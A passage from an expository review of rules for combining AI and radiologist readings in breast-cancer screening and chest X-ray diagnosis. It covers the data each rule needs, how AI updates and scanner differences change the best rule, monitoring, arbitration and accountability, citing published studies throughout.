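Every rule needs paired readings of the same cases, with diagnoses, but each uses them to estimate something different.

| Rule | What the hospital has to estimate |
|---|---|
| OR or AND | The share of positive cases among those that only the AI calls positive, and among those that only the human does |
| Averaging | A weight for each reader and a cutoff, after putting both scores on one scale |
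| Confidence-based selection | A calibration curve for each reader, and how well each curve holds when the readers disagree |

OR and AND need the least data, but even two shares are hard to estimate in screening. Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, ran a commercial AI on 117,709 Norwegian examinations that pairs of radiologists had already read. The AI counts as positive here if it gave its top score of 10, and the radiologists if they recalled the woman. Scaled down to 10,000 examinations, the counts for the newer of two AI versions are:

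| Readings | Examinations | Cancers |
|---|---|---|
| Both positive | 140 | 59 |
| AI only | 931 | 8 |
| Radiologists only | 183 | 4 |
| Both negative | 8,746 | 9 |

These figures treat all interval cancers as missed by the radiologists, although a few may have followed a recall that found nothing.

A study of 10,000 women would therefore contain about 80 cancers but only 12 discordant ones. With four cancers among 183 women, the true share in the radiologist-only group could be anywhere from 0.6% to 5.5% (95% confidence interval). By the criterion from the earlier sections, a miss would have to be at least 17 to 170 times as bad as a false alarm to justify acting on a positive reading from the radiologists alone. For the AI-only group, the range is about 58 to 270. A hospital that considers a miss 100 times as bad could not tell whether to act on either kind of positive.

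Estimating the radiologist-only share to within about a third of its value takes around 35 cancers in that group, which requires screening 86,000 women. A unit that screens 20,000 women a year would need more than four years. Confidence-based selection needs even more data. Dividing each reader's confidence into five bands gives 25 combinations, which is twice the number of discordant cancers in the 10,000-woman study. A smooth calibration curve needs fewer cases, but it may have the wrong shape.

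Even measuring the AI alone takes a large sample. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimates that keeping the margin of error within 5 percentage points requires 150 to 200 screen-detected cancers, or 10,000 to 15,000 examinations. But the study's own trial deployment had only 73 such cancers among 9,266 women, and at that rate 19,000 to 25,000 examinations would be needed.

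### What makes a fitted rule wrong

Collecting this many cases takes years, and the AI, the scanners or the readers are likely to change in that time. *Evolution of an Artificial Intelligence-Powered Application for Mammography* describes a product that its developer updated in months 9 and 15 of live monitoring.

An update can make a rule wrong even if it improves the AI. Between the two versions that Larsen and colleagues compared, the AI's area under the curve for screen-detected cancers rose from 0.949 to 0.976. Its effect on the discordant groups was uneven:

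| | Older version | Newer version |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that only the radiologists found | 95 of 2,392 recalls (4.0%) | 48 of 2,156 recalls (2.2%) |
| Cancers that only the AI scored 10 | 90 of 10,547 women (0.9%) | 89 of 10,953 women (0.8%) |

Because the newer version of the AI misses fewer cancers, a recall by the radiologists that it does not support is less likely to be right. Acting on such a recall was worthwhile with the older version if a miss was at least 24 times as bad as a false alarm, but with the newer version a miss must be at least 44 times as bad. For a hospital that puts the ratio at 30, the best yes/no rule therefore changes from following the radiologists to the AND rule. The update also lowered the scores of some cancers. Eleven cancers that radiologists had detected no longer received the top score, and both radiologists had recorded at least intermediate suspicion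 for three of them.

A different scanner can shift all of an AI's scores. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (Blum, Morant and colleagues, 2026), one AI scored 22,673 Swiss mammograms from three types of scanner. The best single cutoff for all three types was 23 out of 100.

| Scanner | Median score | Flagged at a cutoff of 23 | Sensitivity at a cutoff of 23 | Best cutoff for this scanner |
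|---|---|---|---|---|
| Siemens | 10 | 23.5% | 90.5% | 37 |
| GE | 8 | 22.7% | 90.5% | 30 |
| Philips | 3 | 5.0% | 65.7% | 16 |

Averaging with one set of weights for all three scanners would give the AI's suspicious findings too little influence on Philips images. Separate cutoffs reduced the overall share of flagged examinations from 18.6% to 12.7%, but sensitivity on the Philips scanner rose only to 77.1%. Blum and colleagues conclude that a programme may have to stop using an AI on some scanners.

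The same scanner can also change after a software upgrade. de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues (2023), in *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance*, found that an upgrade roughly tripled the share of women an AI would recall. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, found seven models among 498 British systems, with each model running between two and seven software versions within about a year. They also cite an upgrade that greatly increased an AI's recalls, although a person could hardly see the difference in the images.

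Human readers change too. Suppose a radiologist becomes more cautious about recalling women, and specificity rises from 90% to 95% while sensitivity stays at 80%. A positive call then multiplies the odds of cancer by 16 instead of 8, so a formula that keeps the old weight gives the call too little influence. The mammography formula from the United States failed this way when its developers applied it to the Swedish consensus decisions.

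As earlier sections explained, a change in prevalence affects what calibrated probabilities mean and whether OR or AND is the better choice. A hospital that moves a rule from a clinic for women with symptoms to a screening programme therefore has to refit it.

Some rules look more accurate than they are because their designers chose the threshold on the test data, as Seker and colleagues did. Blum and colleagues also chose and tested their cutoffs on the same mammograms, because they had too few cancers to split the sample. The GE cutoff is based on 21 cancers, and the confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from 70% to 99%. Trying several rules and reporting the best also overstates accuracy. If four rules all have a true sensitivity of 85% and a hospital tests each on a separate sample of 80 cancers, the best result will be about 4 points too high on average. Testing all four on the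 same cancers reduces this error but does not remove it.

### Checking a rule before and during use

A hospital can test a rule safely by running the AI while radiologists read as usual and never see its output. Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues (2024), in *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers Recalled and Not Recalled*, did this for eight months in South Birmingham and reviewed the cases where the AI and the human readers disagreed. Human readers recalled 416 women, and 78 had cancer. The AI gave only a recall or no-recall decision, which is enough to test OR and AND but not the rules that use scores.

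A site can check within weeks whether the AI's threshold suits its images, because counting positive readings does not require a diagnosis. In the trial deployment of Google's AI in London, the investigators had set the thresholds on images from about 2016. After two weeks, the AI was recalling 11.3% of women at one screening service and 12.3% at the other, while the first human readers recalled 3.8% and 5.3%. An OR rule with these thresholds would have recalled at least one woman in nine at each service. The investigators aimed to keep the AI's recall rate within 2 percentage points of the first reader's. After they raised the thresholds, one service just met this target (6.7% against 4.7%), but the other did not (10.0% against 4.7%).

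The hospital learns quickly which recalled women have cancer, but cancers among women whom only the AI flagged may not appear for two or three years. The hospital can shorten the wait by running the current AI version on archived mammograms with known outcomes. The archive should include every scanner and software version still in use, and several hospitals with similar equipment and readers may have to pool their cases. The hospital should choose weights and cutoffs on the older part of the archive, fix them, and test them once on the newer part. The comparison should include the AI alone and the human alone, since either may be better than any combination.

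Once the rule is in use, the hospital can apply statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that *How Do Radiologists Currently Monitor AI in Radiology* describes. Like Vara's monitoring, it raises an alarm when a measure leaves its normal range. A unit that screens 20,000 women a year sees about 385 a week. If the AI normally flags 10.7% of them, or about 41 women, the weekly count should stay between about 23 and 59 when it varies only by chance. If a software upgrade doubled the rate, the alarm would go off within a week. The limits may have to be wider in practice, because the London services varied considerably from week to week.

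As with automatic rule-out, a loss of sensitivity takes much longer to appear. At the Norwegian rate, the unit would see only about eight cancers a year that the radiologists found and the AI missed, so even a doubling would take about a year to detect. Planned changes are easier to check. Before installing a new AI version, the hospital can run the old and new versions on the same archived mammograms and compare the discordant groups, as Larsen and colleagues' data allow. A new scanner has no archive, so the hospital has to return to human reading and run the AI silently on the scanner's images until it has set a new threshold.

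## Fixed rules compared with human review

A hospital can have a person rather than a formula make the final decision, either by showing the radiologist the AI's output or by sending disagreements to arbitration. A person can notice things that a formula has no input for, but may also trust the AI when it is wrong. Every extra review also takes time.

### Doctors who see the AI's answer

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 106 experiments published between 2020 and mid-2023. In more than 95% of the systems tested, a person made the final decision after receiving the AI's input. The human-AI combinations did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two, human or AI, did better alone.

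When people were more accurate than the AI, the teams beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was more accurate, the teams fell 0.54 standard deviations below it. In one of the experiments, Cabrera and colleagues gave people an AI that was right 73% of the time on two tasks. With its help, people improved from 81% to 90% on bird photographs and from 55% to 69% on fake hotel reviews, where they were still less accurate than the AI alone. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse at a task are also worse at judging when to trust the AI.

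The seven clinical studies that Campagner and colleagues analysed follow the same pattern. Doctors recorded a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final diagnosis. The last column, calculated from the published counts, covers the cases in which the AI disagreed and doctors kept their own diagnosis.

| Task | Doctor alone | AI alone | Doctor after seeing the AI | Overrides of the AI that were right |
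|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knee MRI | 76% | 80% | 77% | 46% |
| Heart tracings | 59% | 70% | 66% | 41% |
| Endoscopy, bleeding risk | 73% | 83% | 78% | 39% |
| Endoscopy, small bowel inflammation | 78% | 81% | 80% | 49% |
| Spinal X-rays | 79% | 78% | 88% | 83% |
| Endoscopy, ulcerative colitis | 83% | 80% | 84% | 59% |
| Endoscopy, colorectal growths | 77% | 73% | 80% | 79% |

In the first four studies, always following the AI would have been more accurate than letting the doctors decide. Campagner and colleagues prove that when the final decision keeps every answer on which doctor and AI agree, the team beats the AI only if more than half of the overrides are right. Five of the seven studies used a simulated AI. The two that used a real one, on spinal X-rays and colorectal growths, were among the three in which the doctors' final decisions beat both the doctors alone and the AI alone.

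Doctors can also overturn an error that they and the AI both made, which no sensible rule for combining two yes/no calls can do. Across the seven studies, they corrected 316 of 2,701 such errors. But they abandoned 278 answers that both had got right, so the net gain was 38 decisions out of more than 27,000.

Practice might make doctors better at using the AI. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, reanalysed the experiments from the 2024 meta-analysis. A typical experiment had a single session of about 30 cases and gave participants no feedback on whether they were right. When the AI explained its answers, teams that received feedback did about 0.3 standard deviations better than the human or the AI alone, whichever was better, while teams without feedback did about 0.3 worse. No experiment directly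 compared teams with and without feedback, so other differences between the studies could explain the gap. Learning from feedback is also hard in screening, because a missed cancer may not appear for two or three years.

### An experiment with 227 radiologists

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) investigated why AI assistance so often fails to help. They paid professional radiologists, most of whom worked for companies that read images remotely, to judge chest X-rays from 324 patients. The radiologists saw the image alone, the image with an AI's probabilities, the image with the patient's clinical history, or all three. The AI had learned only from images. Some radiologists read the same patients under all four conditions, at least two weeks apart, so the researchers could measure how the AI's prediction changed the same radiologist's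 opinion of the same X-ray.

Most of the findings have no definitive test, so the investigators used the average opinion of five experienced chest radiologists as the correct answer. "Accuracy" here therefore means agreement with those radiologists, who had seen both the image and the history.

The AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Seeing its predictions moved their probability estimates 18% closer to the AI's, but did not improve their accuracy on average, and they took about 4% longer. Clinical history, however, reduced their average error by 4%. The AI's predictions improved the radiologists' accuracy when the AI was confident that a finding was absent, but reduced it when the AI was unsure.

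The model that best fitted the radiologists' behaviour was

reported log-odds = 0.88 × own log-odds + 0.26 × AI's evidence,

where the AI's evidence is the log-odds of its probability minus the log-odds of the finding's base rate. If the two readings were independent, both weights should be 1.

The first error is that the radiologist gives the AI too little weight. Suppose a finding is present in 10% of patients, the radiologist's own probability is 20%, and the AI's is 1%. By this formula, the radiologist reports 14%. If the readings were independent and correctly weighted, the combined probability would be about 2%.

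The second error is to treat the AI's prediction as independent of what the radiologist has already seen. Suppose the radiologist's own probability is 60% and the AI's is 30%. Because 30% is above the 10% base rate, the radiologist takes it as more evidence for the finding and reports 67%. But both have looked at the same image. If X-rays that make a radiologist 60% sure usually get an AI score above 30% when the finding is present, a score of 30% is a reason to lower the estimate. Agarwal and colleagues observed this mistake when the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%. Radiologists who saw the AI's prediction gave higher probabilities on average than they did without it, although the correct adjustment was downward.

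A logistic regression avoids both errors because it estimates the two weights together from past pairs of readings. Agarwal and colleagues fitted one to the AI's predictions and the reports of radiologists who had seen the patient's history but not the AI's predictions. Its area under the ROC curve was 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone, and it was more accurate than 86% of the radiologists. They measured this on the same readings they had used to fit the weights, but a formula with three fitted numbers can overfit only slightly.

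Other fixed rules lack this advantage. The Bayesian formula from the section on averaging also treats the readings as independent, and OR and AND do not weigh them.

The regression requires a human reading of every case, which cost about $10 per patient in this experiment. Agarwal and colleagues therefore also studied a cheaper policy, which uses the AI's prediction to assign each case to the AI, to a radiologist, or to a radiologist who sees the prediction. For one common finding, the best policy assigned almost every case to the AI if a missed diagnosis cost less than $100. Even when a miss was extremely expensive, radiologists read only 51% of cases, most of them without the AI's prediction. The policy resembles the version of confidence-based selection that uses only the AI's confidence.

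### What the recorded reading leaves out

A formula uses the radiologist's conclusion but not the reasons for it. This does little harm when the conclusion already reflects everything the radiologist knows. For example, a cloudy area on a chest X-ray may be pus from pneumonia or blood from a tumour, and a persistent cough makes pneumonia more likely. When the notes mention the cough, it affects the probability that the radiologist enters into the formula. But if the patient first mentions it a day later, the result stays the same unless someone records a new reading.

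Rare facts are a harder problem, because no set of past cases can supply a weight for a fact that almost never occurs. The psychologist Paul Meehl gave the example of a formula that predicts whether a man will go to the cinema, and an observer who knows that the man has just broken his leg. Campagner and colleagues use the term "broken leg" for cases in which a person rightly overrules an algorithm. An OR rule can discard even facts that come up often. For example, if a radiologist calls a mammogram normal because the suspicious area is an old scar that has not changed in six years, a positive AI reading still sends the woman for tests.

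Radiologists may also change their scores once they know that a formula will use them. Suppose a rule averages two suspicion scores with equal weights and recalls a woman if the result is above 50. A radiologist whose honest score is 70 knows that an AI score of 20 would prevent the recall, and may enter 95 to make a recall more likely. Agarwal and colleagues mention this possibility but did not test it. Their figure of 0.88 comes from reports that no formula was going to overrule.

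### An independent tiebreaker

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) directly compares a fixed procedure with people who receive AI advice. In the procedure, a person and an AI judge a case separately, and if they disagree, a second person who has seen neither answer decides. Baek and colleagues applied the same majority rule to eye photographs.

The investigators simulated the procedure with recorded judgments from ten datasets, covering tasks such as diagnosing skin cancer, spotting fake videos and predicting rearrests. It was more accurate than people with AI advice in all ten, by 4.45 percentage points overall. The difference arose when the first person and the AI disagreed:

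| | Share of all cases | Right decision, person with AI advice | Right decision, independent tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the AI is right | 21% | 34% | 71% |
| Only the first person is right | 13% | 80% | 47% |

People who received advice mostly kept their first answer, whether or not it was right, while the tiebreaker had not given a first answer. By these figures, the procedure gains 0.21 × 37 = 7.8 points when the AI is right and loses 0.13 × 33 = 4.3 points when the AI is wrong.

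Part of the gain comes from the extra person, whom the procedure needs in 22% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. The procedure can also be much less accurate than the AI alone. For fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 87% of the time and people 51%. The procedure would be right about 69% of the time, according to the investigators' formula for independent readers.

### Arbitration in British breast screening

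Arbitrators in a screening programme normally see the earlier opinions before they decide. The British study by Warren and colleagues is the most informative test of this arrangement, because 22 screening readers, working in pairs, actually carried out the 8,732 arbitrations that earlier studies had only simulated. The records came from 50,000 women. As described earlier, arbitration restored specificity but lowered sensitivity from 65.4% to 49.2%. Most of that loss was among cancers that doctors found later:

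| Cancers found | Human or AI positive, before arbitration | Human and AI, after arbitration | Two humans, after arbitration |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the original screening (352) | 99.1% | 92.3% | 92.6% |
| Between screenings (136) | 32.4% | 8.8% | 5.9% |
| At the next screening (235) | 34.0% | 8.1% | 5.5% |

The arbitrators overruled the AI on 93 women with cancer, and 80 of these cancers were found only after the original screening. They also correctly overruled it on 2,307 women without cancer, about 25 for every cancer they dismissed.

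A rule that recalled all these women would not have found all 93 cancers. Experts had marked the tumour's true position in 84 of them. The AI had missed that position entirely in 36 and located it at least in part in 48. In 24 of those 48 it had marked only the tumour, and in most of the others it had also marked healthy tissue. If further tests had found only those 48 cancers, the rule would have caused about 48 false alarms for each cancer found.

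Earlier mammograms may explain some of the wrong decisions. Three quarters of the 93 women had one, compared with about half of the women in the AI group whose cases went to arbitration. The AI does not use earlier images, but readers often said that those images had changed their decision. An area that looks the same as it did three years earlier is usually, but not always, harmless. The arbitrators also knew which marks came from the AI, and 15 of the 21 who answered a survey said they only "somewhat trusted" it.

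Arbitration takes up much of the time the AI saves. The companion study, *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, calculated the workload for 115,973 women at five screening services and included double reading of the cases that the AI could not process.

| | Two human readers | One human reader and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening readings by humans | 249,916 | 133,943 | −46.4% |
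| Arbitrations | 7,740 | 12,408 | +60.3% |
| Total time, in single readings | 288,616 | 195,983 | −32.1% |

The total assumes that an arbitration takes as long as five ordinary readings. Warren and colleagues make the same assumption and report a 40% saving, but their own counts give about 34%, close to the companion study's result.

Without arbitration, the saving in the companion study would have been up to 54% instead of 32%, but women would have had extra appointments. In Warren and colleagues' data, an OR rule would have avoided 5,283 arbitrations but recalled about 4,000 more women for further tests. An ordinary reading takes 30 to 60 seconds and an arbitration takes up to five minutes of reader time, far less than the extra imaging and possible biopsy after a recall. In the German study by Lehnen and colleagues, a consensus meeting likewise reduced the number of women recalled from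 1,848 to 704.

The reader study also shows why simulations can overstate the benefit of an AI reader. In the companion study, replacing a human reader with the AI raised the cancer detection rate by 18% to 20% before arbitration. After real arbitration, Warren and colleagues found 7.8 cancers per 1,000 women with the AI and 7.6 without it, a difference that could be due to chance.

### Who is responsible for the decision

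The usual argument for a human decision is that someone must be accountable for it. Berger, Analytis and colleagues point out that the law can hold a human expert responsible but not an algorithm, and that the EU's AI Act calls for human oversight of high-stakes uses. British screening rules require two human readers, and the programme's software requires a reason for every recall, which the AI in the companion study did not provide. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* describes interviews by Hassan and colleagues in which clinicians regarded the ability to understand and override an AI's conclusion as an essential safety feature.

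Supporters of a fixed rule can reply that it makes errors easier to trace. The hospital can test the rule on thousands of archived cases before using it on patients, publish the error rates, and later reconstruct any decision from the two recorded readings. When a radiologist sees the AI's output first, nobody can tell afterwards which of them caused a mistake. Assistance also affects radiologists differently. In the experiment by Agarwal and colleagues, 48% became more accurate with the AI, and neither experience nor unassisted accuracy reliably predicted who would. A hospital that offers the AI to all its radiologists may therefore help some radiologists' patients and harm others' without knowing it.

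Giving radiologists the formal right to make the final decision also does not guarantee real oversight. Radiologists who are short of time may accept whatever the AI suggests, and may lose skill if they do so for years, but they would still be legally responsible. A fixed rule makes it clearer that the hospital chose how to weigh missed cancers against false alarms.

But the clear record also makes the rule's worst errors hard to defend. In the counts from Lehnen and colleagues, an AND rule would dismiss 625 women whom the radiologist wanted to recall, eight of whom had cancer. Each of those eight could later find a record showing that a doctor had correctly called her mammogram suspicious and a formula had cancelled the recall. An OR rule would recall 961 women whom the radiologist considered healthy, of whom 939 had no detected cancer. It is unclear whether the radiologist, the hospital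 or the AI's manufacturer should answer for such a decision. *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a review of 140 studies, found that investigators often discuss accountability but rarely test it.

As a compromise, a hospital can let radiologists exempt individual cases from the rule if they record a reason, and then check whether the exemptions help. If a missed cancer is 50 times as bad as a false alarm, restoring recalls that the rule cancelled is worthwhile when more than about 2% of those women have cancer. If both errors are equally bad, more than half of the exemptions have to be right. In four of Campagner and colleagues' seven studies, half or fewer of the doctors' overrides were right.
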